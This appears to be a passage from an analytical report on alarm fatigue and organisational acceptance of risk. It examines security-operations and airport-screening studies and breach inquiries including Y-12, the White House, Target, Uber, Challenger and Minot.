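Such percentages often come from companies that sell security products. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a Vectra survey of hundreds of security professionals, who complained that false alarms caused burnout and let real threats slip past. They may well be right, but Vectra sells threat detection, and a survey of opinions cannot measure how many threats respondents missed. Yang and colleagues noted that earlier research had also relied on asking people and that quantitative evidence was lacking.

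In the most recent field study, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested analysts' judgement instead. They showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each was a true security problem and why. The analysts answered correctly in 83 per cent of cases but could hardly ever justify their answers correctly.

Analysts may have recognised familiar alarms without being able to say how, as experts in many fields do. They may also have relied on a shortcut, such as the name of the rule that raised the alarm. Both would work on an ordinary day, but the shortcut would fail if an attacker triggered a familiar-looking alarm. The overall accuracy of 83 per cent does not distinguish misses from false alarms, and the participants knew that someone was checking their answers. Moosmann and colleagues did not set out to measure repetition, so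 the study cannot show whether analysts judged an alarm less carefully after seeing it a hundred times.

When an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert during normal work, outsiders may learn of it only after a breach, as happened with the retailer Target in 2013.

### Covert tests at airports

Covert testers avoid that problem by bringing the threat themselves. In June 2015 ABC News reported that testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through United States airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the checkpoints. In November 2017 ABC News, citing an unnamed source, reported a failure rate of roughly 80 per cent in a second round of tests.

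The government confirmed the failures but not these numbers, because the detailed results were classified. The apparent improvement from 96 to 80 per cent therefore comes from press reports, and the two rounds may have used different items or methods. After the 2015 report, the department reassigned the TSA's acting head. The inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress the results were troubling and blamed technology, procedures and human error. In 2017 his office published a short summary that again named weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures.

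Roth also explained that the 2015 tests assessed the checkpoint as a whole. A mock bomb may pass because the scanner doesn't show it, because the rules don't require a search, or because an officer misses it in a clear image. Only the last could be due to habituation, and the officer might instead have missed the item because such items are rare or because she had never seen one like it.

The reported rates are also much higher than the miss rates in most laboratory searches for rare targets, although players of the online game missed the rarest items at nearly the 2017 rate. Rarity could explain a large share of the airport failures, but equipment and procedures probably contributed too.

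To detect habituation, the testers would have needed to compare officers who had seen different numbers of similar harmless bags. They would also have needed to count false alarms, since a checkpoint could catch every mock bomb by searching every passenger.

### What each setting can measure

The table compares the main studies by what they recorded. "Load" means the total number of alarms or alerts, and "repetition" means the same alarm or alert occurring again.

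| Study | Records people's responses? | Load or repetition? | Knows how many threats were real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues, hospital monitors | No | Load | Yes, among the alarms checked |
| Bonafide and colleagues, nurses | Yes, on video | Load from one patient | Yes, among the filmed alarms, but few were actionable |
| Ancker and colleagues, prescribing alerts | Yes, as clicks | Both, separately | No |
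| Yang and colleagues, network alerts | No | Load | Only attacks that someone discovered |
| Moosmann and colleagues, analysts | Yes, in a test | Neither | Yes, for the alarms shown |
| Covert airport tests | Yes, as pass or fail | Neither | Yes, because testers planted them |

The study that best isolates repetition does not show which dismissed alerts were mistakes. The airport tests count mistakes exactly but do not measure the effect of repetition. Based on the hospital results, people probably respond less when there are many alarms and when the same message repeats. Those results also suggest that much of this is people sensibly choosing which alarms to act on, at least where nobody is trying to exploit it.

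An operations centre could combine the two kinds of measurement by planting simulated attacks that resemble benign triggers. Some would set off a type of alert an analyst has dismissed five times, and others a type she has dismissed 500 times, on days with equal numbers of alerts. If she missed more of the familiar type, even when the evidence on her screen was equally clear, workload could not explain the difference. She might still have learnt to distrust that type of alert, so the centre would also need to record whether she opened the evidence before dismissing each alert.

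## Inquiries into breaches in which alarms were discounted

Investigators of a breach know that at least one warning was real, which gives them an advantage over researchers on a hospital ward. They can ask who received the warning, what that person did and what else had gone wrong. They usually know much less about the harmless alarms that came before it.

### The Y-12 nuclear complex, July 2012

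The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that holds most of the country's bomb-grade uranium. They hammered on the walls, spray-painted slogans and splashed blood. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) appeared a month later.

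The sensors at Y-12 worked. *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says* (Huotari, 2012) describes a letter from the contracting officer at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the site. The letter said that the activists had set off many alarms and that the plans for answering several alarms at once were inadequate. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told a U.S. House hearing that guards should have arrived within a minute or two after several sensors went off.

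Several alarms together can be far stronger evidence than one. Suppose an animal trips the sensors on each fence in one ten-minute period out of 50. If the false alarms on three fences are independent, all three will occur in the same period once in 125,000 periods, or about every two years and five months. A storm could trip all three at once, so false clusters would be more common than this. But a guard who has correctly learnt that single alarms mean little would still be wrong to treat a cluster the same way.

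Two officers inside the building had a chance to catch the activists early. One checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules allowed for this purpose only if it was locked in position. The activists were cutting a fence at the time and appeared in the picture, but he did not notice them. The other silenced a local alarm without looking through the gun port or the viewing glass beside him. Officers also heard the activists hammering and took it for maintenance work. They told the inspector general's staff that workers often turned up in the dark without warning. The NNSA questioned this, and the shift superintendent's office said that roofers and others did work early in the morning but that there was an approval process. The inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts.

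The evidence on earlier false alarms is patchy. At the House hearing, the inspector general, Gregory Friedman, said squirrels and other animals had caused a huge number of them and that the guards were, from his point of view, somewhat "numb". A committee member mentioned 200 false alarms but did not say over what period, and no witness confirmed the number. The best figures come from the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). Auditors found that a new alarm system, which the site had begun introducing about eight months before the breach, raised the number of false and nuisance alarms by nearly 25 per cent. The new system was more sensitive than the old one, but the site had connected it to the old sensors.

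The same auditors calculated that false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35 per cent of all alarms at Y-12 in an average month. This figure is hard to compare with the 87 to 99 per cent in the children's hospital. The remaining alarms at Y-12 can hardly have been caused by intruders, so most presumably had an authorised cause, and the share that signalled a real threat must have been close to zero. The figure also covers May 2012 to July 2014, nearly all of it after the breach, when the site was already trying to reduce false alarms. Nobody has published the rate that the guards on duty on the night of the breach were used to.

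Of all the guards' actions, silencing the alarm looks most like habituation. Looking through the glass would have taken the officer almost no effort, so the trouble of checking does not explain why he didn't. He may have distrusted the alarm so completely that even a glance seemed pointless, or he may have assumed that his colleague with the camera was dealing with it. The colleague made a different error, since he did respond. He may have searched the picture carelessly because he expected an animal, but someone who had never experienced a false alarm could also miss a small figure at night.

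Gusterson (2015) gives a simpler version, in which wildlife set off the motion detectors so often that the guards assumed every alarm was false and ignored them. He adds that one guard was chatting instead of watching the feed from a working camera. If so, that guard's inattention can be explained without a history of false alarms.

Kirk Garland, the first guard to reach the activists, disputes much of the criticism of him. The inspector general's staff wrote that he stayed in his vehicle for a time to answer a phone call, did not secure the area and kept looking away from the trespassers. The security contractor dismissed him two weeks after the breach. Garland told Oak Ridge Today that he had called for backup and given verbal commands, which the activists obeyed, and that he saw no reason to draw a weapon on unarmed people of their age. The nun, Megan Rice, said in an interview cited by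 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that she never saw him take his eyes off the group. This dispute concerns what Garland did after he met the intruders, so it has little bearing on whether repeated alarms had dulled anyone's response.

The inquiry named many other causes. A fixed camera where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 rated its cameras one grade below "critical", so repairs could wait, whereas a sister plant in Texas gave them the top grade. Staff who tested the equipment checked only that it sent a signal, and missed a failed feature that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. Officers often learned a device was broken only when they tried to use it. To save money, the guard contractor had ended nightly patrols of the interior, and the NNSA had dropped a planned barrier around the building.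 One contractor ran the equipment and another the guards, and federal officials believed they could not order repairs as long as some substitute was in place.

That substitute was usually a guard sent to look at whatever had set off the alarm. A senior NNSA security official thought that overuse of this measure, together with the false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. This is plausible, because wherever a camera was broken, guards had to go outside instead of checking a screen, which made every false alarm more work to check. The reasoning in the section on base rates implies that a guard in that position would begin to skip checks even if his attention were perfect.

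A member of the House committee described a contrasting case, an Air Force base with nuclear missiles where tumbleweed, snowdrifts and animals set off alarms many times a day. He had visited the base and watched the crew check them, so frequent false alarms do not always lead people to ignore them. But crews are likely to be more careful when they know a congressman is watching, and one visit could not show how they respond on an ordinary night shift.

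After the breach, Y-12 repaired its cameras and sensors and set a 24-hour limit for critical repairs. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reports the site's claim that it had greatly reduced false and nuisance alarms. The 2015 auditors, however, warned that prolonged high rates could still hurt the operators' morale. The site changed so many things at once that no one can tell from any later improvement how much the false alarms had contributed to the breach.

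### The White House, September 2014

At 7:19 p.m. on 19 September 2014, Omar Gonzalez climbed the north fence of the White House. He reached the front doors in less than 30 seconds and ran inside. The President had left by helicopter a few minutes earlier. The fullest public account is *2014 White House Fence Jumping Incident* (2016), from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the Secret Service.

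Many officers never heard an alarm, for at least three reasons. First, in September 2013 the Secret Service installed new notification devices that could not sound aloud inside the mansion. Officers at a post west of the fence pressed the button that set off the system, but the devices indoors stayed silent. Second, an alarm panel at an emergency response post east of the front doors also made no sound, so the team there reacted only when they heard a yell from the fence. Third, the system announced the intruder in the operations centre at about the volume of a telephone, and nobody could hear it over the noise.

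Accounts differ on who wanted the indoor devices silent. According to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, based on a summary of the department's first review, White House staff had asked for the front-door alarm to be muted. DHS OIG later traced the decision to meetings in November 2012, where members of the Secret Service's Uniformed Division and Presidential Protective Division made the request. The later account deserves more weight because it gives the date and setting of the decision and follows interviews with more than 40 employees. Both accounts could be true if the Secret Service's representatives were passing on a complaint from the household.

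The Secret Service said managers had removed the alarm sound to limit panic and disruption. That is a complaint about noise, and it would apply to true alarms as much as to false ones. It does not show that the old alarms had often been wrong or that officers had stopped responding to them. The managers removed the sound for everyone, including people who might have responded at once.

Habituation also cannot explain why the officer inside the front doors was late. She was responsible for locking them, but her device was silent and she did not receive the first radio messages. She began to act when she saw a colleague outside with his gun drawn, but Gonzalez knocked her down before she could lock the doors. At least one officer in the operations centre still responded to the visual alarm. He noticed a signal on the panel as Gonzalez reached the top of the fence, and instinctively shouted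 "jumper".

The staff's knowledge of their own equipment did weaken over time. Sergeants were told by email in September 2013 that the devices in the mansion would not announce an alarm and that nobody should report this as a fault. A year later, many officers and supervisors were surprised to learn of it. Some had presumably taken the silence in the mansion to mean that all was well, which is closer to automation complacency than to the false-alarm effect. The Secret Service had also made silence its official standard, so this was not normalisation of deviance in the strict sense, which requires a departure from the standard.

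The breach had many other causes. Radio messages did not reach many officers, and the radios were out of date. Bushes and parked cars blocked the view, the fence was low, and construction work had left a gap in its ornamental spikes. A dog handler was on a private telephone call. Officers also relied on barriers they had no recent reason to doubt. The officer outside the doors held his fire and let Gonzalez pass because he assumed the doors were locked, and other officers had assumed that nobody could get through the bushes in front of them.

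The Uniformed Division's White House branch was also 96 officers short. About half of the 20 or more officers directly involved in trying to stop Gonzalez were working overtime. Those officers said they had not felt unduly tired or distracted that night, although colleagues described schedules that wore them down over weeks. People may misjudge their own alertness when they are tired, as they may when they are habituated.

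### Target, November and December 2013

Thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target by putting malicious software on its tills. They first entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's security staff received a warning and considered it, unlike the officer at the White House doors.

The best-known account of the Target breach is an article by Michael Riley and colleagues in Bloomberg Businessweek in March 2014. Target had installed a new detection tool from FireEye about six months before the theft. The tool raised an alert about unknown malicious software on 30 November and more alerts on 2 December. Specialists in Bangalore who monitored the system for Target passed the warning to the security team at its Minneapolis headquarters, which did not act on it. Staff had also turned off a function that would have deleted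 such software automatically. Target removed the software in mid-December, after federal officials told the company about suspicious card payments.

Target confirmed the article's central point in a public statement, saying that its team had evaluated a small amount of the intruders' activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published their own analysis later in March, but they relied heavily on press reports, so their agreement with the article is only weak confirmation.

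No one has published how many similar alerts the team had received or how many had proved false. The company said only that it logged a vast number of technical events each week. This is the most important gap in the case, because ignoring the alert would be hard to defend if four of the previous five had been serious, while most competent analysts would have put it aside after 5,000 harmless ones.

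If Target's statement is accurate, the team saw the alert and judged the evidence insufficient, which suggests a strict criterion more than a failure to notice. Habituation could still have influenced that judgement by making the analysts read less of the alert, but nobody outside the company can tell how closely they read it. The alert's wording would not have helped, because it gave a generic label to software that the tool had not encountered before, much as the nurses' text messages said only "monitor".

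The two teams' different responses also need explaining. The specialists in Bangalore, who watched such alerts for a living, still thought this one worth passing on. The Minneapolis team may have received warnings from many more sources and become less responsive to all of them, or it may simply have had less faith in a new tool. According to the article, some people familiar with Target's security operations thought the staff might still have been sceptical of the tool, and the manager of the operations centre had left in October without a replacement. That vacancy could have delayed a decision even if everyone involved was alert.

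The thieves also benefited from weak separation within Target's network. A contractor's login should not have led to the tills, and stronger barriers between parts of the network might have stopped them before they set off the alert. Target had deliberately disabled automatic deletion, a common choice because the function can also remove harmless software that a business needs. The response to the alert therefore depended on a person's judgement.

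### Egypt's exercises before the October 1973 war

An adversary can cause false alarms deliberately. The textbook chapter *Locks and Alarms* observes that a burglar can defeat an alarm merely by persuading the guards that it has become unreliable. Egypt did something similar to Israel on a far larger scale.

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Egypt had gathered its troops under cover of an exercise that began on 1 October. It had held such exercises before, and its chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, wrote in his memoirs that he had called up reservists 22 times that year before the call-up that led to war. Israel had responded to an earlier alarm in the spring of 1973 by raising its readiness and mobilising some of its forces at considerable expense, although its head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely.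 No attack came, which increased confidence in Zeira and made another alert harder to justify.

The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry led by the president of the Supreme Court, published its first findings in April 1974. It emphasized above all a fixed belief known in Israel as "the conception", rather than the effect of earlier false alarms, although the history looks like a case of crying wolf. The conception held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Intelligence officers who believed this had a ready explanation for each warning sign. They attributed the Egyptian build-up to another exercise and the Syrian one to fear of an Israeli attack.

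Three facts support the commission's emphasis over habituation. First, Israeli analysts kept noticing the signs but misinterpreted them. On 5 October they described the Egyptian deployment in detail and still judged war improbable. Second, the conception also explains why they misread Syria, where Egypt's exercises could have had at most an indirect effect. Third, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote in the first days of October that the exercise might be cover for an attack. He had the same kind of reports as his superiors, who did not pass his warning up the chain.

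Repetition still mattered because it added evidence for the conception. Each exercise that ended peacefully seemed to confirm that the exercises were not preparations for an attack, so the false-alarm effect worked by strengthening a belief. The analysts still read reports of troop movements, which habituated analysts might have stopped doing, but they thought they knew what the reports meant.

Their inference was reasonable as far as it went. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of past occasions and s the number on which it happened. After 22 call-ups without a war, the chance of war on the next would be 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent. Israel should still have mobilised if failing to prepare for an attack did more than 23 times as much harm as a needless mobilisation. More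 than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war, so many people would put the ratio well above 23. But a government that mobilised on every occasion would have done so 23 times in ten months, taking reservists away from their jobs each time.

The rule was unreliable because it used past call-ups to predict the next one, while Egypt chose when to stop rehearsing and attack. Each time Egypt called up its reservists without attacking, the next call-up appeared safer and so became better cover. Israel could have avoided this mistake only by looking for evidence that an exercise would not produce. One such sign came on 4 and 5 October, when the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, a step with no obvious place in a routine exercise.

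Early on 6 October, a highly placed source told Israel that war would begin that day, and its leaders started to mobilise within hours. Their speed suggests that they could still respond to a warning but had been waiting for stronger evidence than troop movements.

### Uber, September 2022

Uber published an account of its September 2022 breach four days after discovering it. An attacker had obtained a contractor's password, probably by buying it from criminals who had infected the contractor's own device. Uber's login system also required the contractor to approve each attempt on a second device. The attacker tried repeatedly, sending the contractor a request each time. This requirement blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request, which let the attacker reach other employees' accounts and several internal systems.

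Uber did not say how many requests the contractor received, over how long, or how they were worded. It also did not say how many genuine requests the contractor approved in an ordinary week, which is the nearest equivalent to a history of false alarms. Nearly every request a person normally sees comes from her own login, so she has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless and may approve it from habit.

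Habit cannot fully explain the approval if the contractor knowingly refused the earlier requests. A contractor who had merely habituated to the requests would have left them unanswered, which would have kept the attacker out. The contractor instead approved the last one, which looks more like giving in after repeated refusals. Each refusal had been followed by another interruption, and approving one request seemed likely to stop them.

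The person who claimed responsibility told security researchers that he had also contacted the contractor while posing as Uber IT staff. Uber did not mention this in its account, and an intruder's boasts are poor evidence. If he was telling the truth, the contractor may have approved the request because someone who seemed trustworthy had explained it. Deception would then be the main cause, and the repeated requests would mostly have made the explanation believable.

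The repeated requests may also have succeeded without any change in the contractor. Suppose a person has a constant 2 per cent chance of approving any one false request by mistake. After 50 requests, the chance that she has approved at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. An attacker who can send unlimited requests will therefore usually succeed eventually, even if the person remains equally careful throughout.

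The three explanations lead to different predictions. If people approve from habit, mistakes should come early and quickly, before they realise that something is odd. If attackers wear people down, approvals should become more likely as the requests continue, and people should be able to say afterwards that they knew something was wrong. If every request carries the same chance of a slip, the approval rate should stay level. A company with records of many such attacks could test these predictions, but a single case like Uber's is consistent with all three explanations.

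Approval fatigue can mean that a person stops reading requests or that she reads them and gives in. The outcome is the same for the company, but a clearer request would help only a person who has stopped reading. Someone who gives in needs a limit on how often a stranger can send requests, or a way to refuse that blocks further ones.

### What case reports can show

The five cases differ in how far people noticed the warning, and none comes with a full record of earlier alarms.

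| Case | Did the people responsible notice the warning? | What is known of earlier harmless warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | Yes, but one silenced an alarm without looking | Frequent, with no published rate for the night |
| White House | Many did not, because the alarm was silent or too quiet | No published count |
| Target | Yes, and they judged it not urgent | No published count |
| October 1973 | Yes, and they explained it as an exercise | 22 call-ups that year, by an Egyptian general's account |
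| Uber | Yes, and the contractor at first did not approve | Number of requests not published |

Investigators rarely count how often guards discount alarms at sites where nothing has gone wrong, which limits what anyone can conclude about causes. Suppose that guards at 600 of 1,000 warehouses silence the buzzer without looking, and that burglars get into ten warehouses for unrelated reasons. On average, six of the ten inquiries will find a guard who silenced the buzzer without looking, and each inspector may reasonably regard this as a cause. Inspectors would have to visit the other 990 warehouses to learn that guards at 594 of them, also 60 per cent, have the same habit.

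These inquiries also seldom count the times when ignoring an alarm was right. The Y-12 inquiry's description of the officer's conduct does not show whether he had silenced one alarm without looking or a thousand. If it was a thousand, and animals had set off all but one, his policy had saved a great deal of effort before it failed. Whether it was a bad policy depends on how much harm one miss could do, which at a uranium store is enormous.

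Hindsight makes the real warning stand out. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. They rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. People who study a breach likewise know which alert, exercise or noise to pick out, while the staff at the time saw it among many others. Thomas D'Agostino, the head of the NNSA, told the House committee that federal reports had contained signs of Y-12's problems, but that too many indicators had obscured the important ones.

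Praise before a breach can be as unreliable as criticism after it. Y-12's managers and federal overseers rated its security highly until the night of the breach, and Friedman called it the Fort Knox of the department. Afterwards, officials and legislators found many faults. Some were already well documented, since federal inspectors had identified serious problems in 2008. But a list compiled after a failure tends to include weaknesses that had existed at the site for years and that other sites may share.

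Witnesses also have their own interests. Garland was trying to get his job back, the contractors were trying to keep their contracts, and members of Congress were arguing about a bill that would have reduced federal oversight. Target was facing lawsuits. "Complacency" can suit managers as an explanation because it blames the guards, while "too many false alarms" can suit guards because it blames the equipment. These interests do not make either explanation false, but an outsider should look for records that do not depend on anyone's memory.

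Case reports are most useful for showing that something can happen. The Y-12 inquiry shows that a trained officer at one of the best-funded sites in the country silenced a real alarm without looking. No laboratory experiment could have established this, and it shows that high stakes alone are not enough to keep people responsive. The White House report shows that a warning can also fail because someone has silenced it, a cause that a theory of habituation would leave out. These reports do not establish how often either failure occurs, or whether fewer false alarms would have prevented it.

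An inquiry could narrow this gap at little extra expense. After a breach, investigators could search the previous three months of the alarm log for every alarm of the same type that the same people had handled. They could calculate how often someone looked before silencing the alarm, and check whether that share had fallen. If the officer at Y-12 had looked through the glass nine times in ten in May and one time in ten by late July, habituation or growing distrust would be a likely explanation. If he had never looked, it would be more useful to ask who had trained him and whether any supervisor had checked.

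## How organisations come to accept exceptions

Guards who silence a buzzer without looking at the screen can let a danger through because they have stopped noticing the alarm. An organisation can also let a danger through after its staff have noticed, discussed and recorded it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed her theory of the normalisation of deviance to explain one such case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

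In the archives, Vaughan found a clear decision procedure that people had followed consistently. She had expected to find misconduct. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official inquiry made managers at NASA, the American space agency, look amoral and reckless.

### The O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. The second ring was meant as a backup for the first. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

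In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a cycle that began when a booster came back damaged. Engineers officially acknowledged the sign of danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. After each safe return, they treated the accepted damage as normal and judged the next damage against it rather than against the original design.

Small exceptions add up quickly. Suppose a warehouse requires guards to reach the fence within two minutes of an alarm, and a supervisor reviews their times every month. Each month, he accepts times up to a fifth over the previous month's limit. After a year, he could be accepting almost 18 minutes, about nine times the original limit.

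The table shows how the standard for the rings moved. Each ring was about 0.28 inches thick.

| When | What engineers found | What they had expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches eroded from a first ring | No damage | Flights continued, and nobody raised the erosion at the top-level review for the next one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Little or no damage | They accepted up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory |
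| January 1985 | Soot behind the first ring in several joints, and heat marks on a second ring | The first ring would stop the gas | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | 0.171 inches eroded from a first ring that had never sealed, and 0.032 from the second | At most 0.090 inches | NASA imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

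The 1984 decision left a margin of only about 5 per cent between the worst erosion the engineers predicted and the most they had shown a ring could survive. The following year, a ring lost nearly twice the predicted maximum. The engineers explained that their prediction applied only to rings that had sealed. This one had not, and they thought putty in the joint had hidden the fault during a pre-launch pressure test. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that a failed prediction for one kind of joint should have cast doubt on the similar prediction for the others.

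The remedy was to test at higher pressure, but the test blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. In the joints at the rocket nozzle, the share of flights with erosion or escaping gas rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent as NASA raised the test pressure in two steps. The engineers knew about this effect, but they preferred a properly seated ring with some erosion to one that might not seal, and they trusted the second ring as a backup. Frequent erosion therefore came to look like evidence that the joint was working as predicted.

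That trust conflicted with NASA's decision in December 1982 to stop classifying the second ring as a reliable backup. NASA made the change because the joint could open under pressure and stop that ring from sealing. Managers approved a waiver so that flights could continue, and several later testified that they still expected the backup to work in nearly all cases.

The launch constraint of 1985 was supposed to ground the shuttle until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy took it to mean that he had to address the problem at each review, and he waived the constraint every time. That December, a Thiokol engineer asked for the problem to be formally closed, although the company was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's last launch, staff marked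 the problem as closed in the tracking system, which Mulloy later called an error.

### Why attentive people accepted the damage

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes three kinds of warning that are easy to discount. A mixed signal is followed by good news, as when a damaged shuttle booster preceded several undamaged ones. A weak signal seems unlikely to recur. After the damage of January 1985, engineers suspected the cold, but they did not expect Florida to have another run of freezing nights like it. A routine signal occurs so often that people expect it. The shuttle always returned with some damage, so damage alone did not cause alarm.

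The safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every shuttle flight had a 3 per cent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 48 per cent of the time. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the launch decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving each shot makes the next seem safer.

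Vaughan also blames the pressure the engineers were under. NASA had won political support for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, so everyone knew that delays were expensive. The agency's technical culture also required an engineer with a bad feeling about the rings to support it with data before he could stop a launch, and the schedule left no time for the tests that would have provided the data.

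This worked against the engineers on the night before the launch. Thiokol recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the lowest at any previous launch, but its charts also showed problems on a flight at 75°F. NASA managers attacked the argument, and four Thiokol managers then withdrew the recommendation.

A simple count of flights with and without damage would have strengthened the engineers' case. The participants compared only flights with damaged rings, which were spread across a range of temperatures. The pattern became clear when the commission included the undamaged flights. The main booster joints had shown damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Guards who record alarms but not quiet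 nights could miss a similar pattern.

Senior managers might have intervened, but they depended on summaries from below. In *System Effects*, Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody tries to conceal it. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis of the ring damage included the effect of cold. By the time it reached the top-level review, it had shrunk to a single chart with no mention of temperature.

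Vaughan concludes that the managers obeyed every NASA rule on launch decisions, which may be too generous. The Rogers Commission found that the project office had not told the next level of management about the launch constraint, although NASA's procedures required it to. Vaughan's claim holds only if that requirement does not count as a launch rule. The narrower claim that people thought they were following the rules is easier to defend.

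Not everyone accepted the damage. The NASA engineer Leon Ray wrote in 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable, and Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that it could kill people. Vaughan answers that even the worried Thiokol engineers continued to recommend flight in official reviews. Her theory therefore explains the organisation's decisions better than it explains what each engineer believed.

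### How acceptance and habituation feed each other

Engineers on NASA's shuttle programme paid more attention to the damaged O-rings even as they accepted more damage. In 1985 they compiled a history of the damage, briefed headquarters and set up a task force. Habituation would have made them react less to each damaged ring.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in February 2003 is a less clear-cut case. A piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted ring damage. The board compares the engineers' record of past experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each larger anomaly. But it found no series of memos expressing concern about foam like the one the booster engineers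 had left.

Habituation could explain why few people raised concerns about foam hitting the space shuttle, but so could a belief from the start that foam was harmless. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles even before the first flight and had budgeted for repairs, so engineers treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The agency also had a formal category, "in-family", for anomalies within past experience, which staff were meant to give less attention. When an unusually large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, three months before Columbia's final launch, managers gave the event a lower status than they had given earlier ones.

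When an organisation accepts an exception, it could lead its guards to habituate. Suppose the warehouse owner reviews the north sensor, decides that the bush setting it off is harmless and marks its alarms "known issue". Even if the review is careful and correct, the guard will now see the same label every night, with official permission to ignore the alarms, and may soon stop looking at the picture beside the label.

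Habituation can also make acceptance easier. A guard who no longer looks at the pictures has nothing unusual to report. At the next review, the owner finds a year of alarms with no suspicious entries, takes this as evidence that the alarms are harmless, and decides that a weekly check of the fence will do. But the log may lack suspicious entries only because nobody looked at the pictures.

Replacing the guard would help to distinguish habituation from organisational acceptance. A newcomer has not heard the buzzer hundreds of times, so she should respond to it more strongly than her predecessor did. If the organisation has accepted the exception, however, her colleagues will explain why nobody walks to the fence. Vaughan observes that newcomers who object to a practice may give in once they learn the reasoning and hear that this is how things are done. A new guard who walks to the fence for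 a week and then stops after a talk with her supervisor has probably learnt a norm. If she stops gradually and nobody has said anything to her, habituation or distrust is more likely.

### The Minot warheads and practical drift

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were on board. The bomber was supposed to carry only cruise missiles with inert payloads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* explains that four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off and did not follow the procedures. An officer in the bomber's crew had the last chance to find the warheads before take-off, but he inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones. The warheads sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours, until a crew there followed the procedure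 and found them.

Individual carelessness alone probably does not explain the number of skipped checks. If each of four groups independently skipped its check on one flight in 20, all four would skip on the same flight only once in 160,000 flights. If a shared habit raised each group's rate to one flight in two, all four would skip on one flight in 16. The groups may also have relied on one another, since a person who thinks three others have looked has less reason to look himself.

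A Defense Science Board (2007) task force, led by retired Air Force general Larry Welch, examined the systemic causes for the US Defense Department and made 16 recommendations. *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Welch as telling senators that nuclear inspections had become increasingly limited, until they no longer really showed whether units were ready. This resembles what happened at NASA, where the people responsible for the standard also gradually let it weaken.

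The skipped checks fit Vaughan's theory less well. NASA engineers brought the damage to a meeting and argued that it was acceptable, whereas people at Minot apparently took shortcuts without asking anyone to approve them. Press accounts of the Air Force's own investigation said that airmen had replaced the official schedule for moving missiles with an informal one, but not how long they had used it.

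In his 2000 book *Friendly Fire*, the sociologist and former army officer Scott Snook described a closer match, an accident over northern Iraq in April 1994 in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters and killed 26 people. The rules required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters routinely went in earlier. Their crews also used the wrong identification code because nobody had told them that the area had a different one. The fighter pilots did not expect to find friendly helicopters, and the controllers who should have coordinated the two groups did not prevent the attack.

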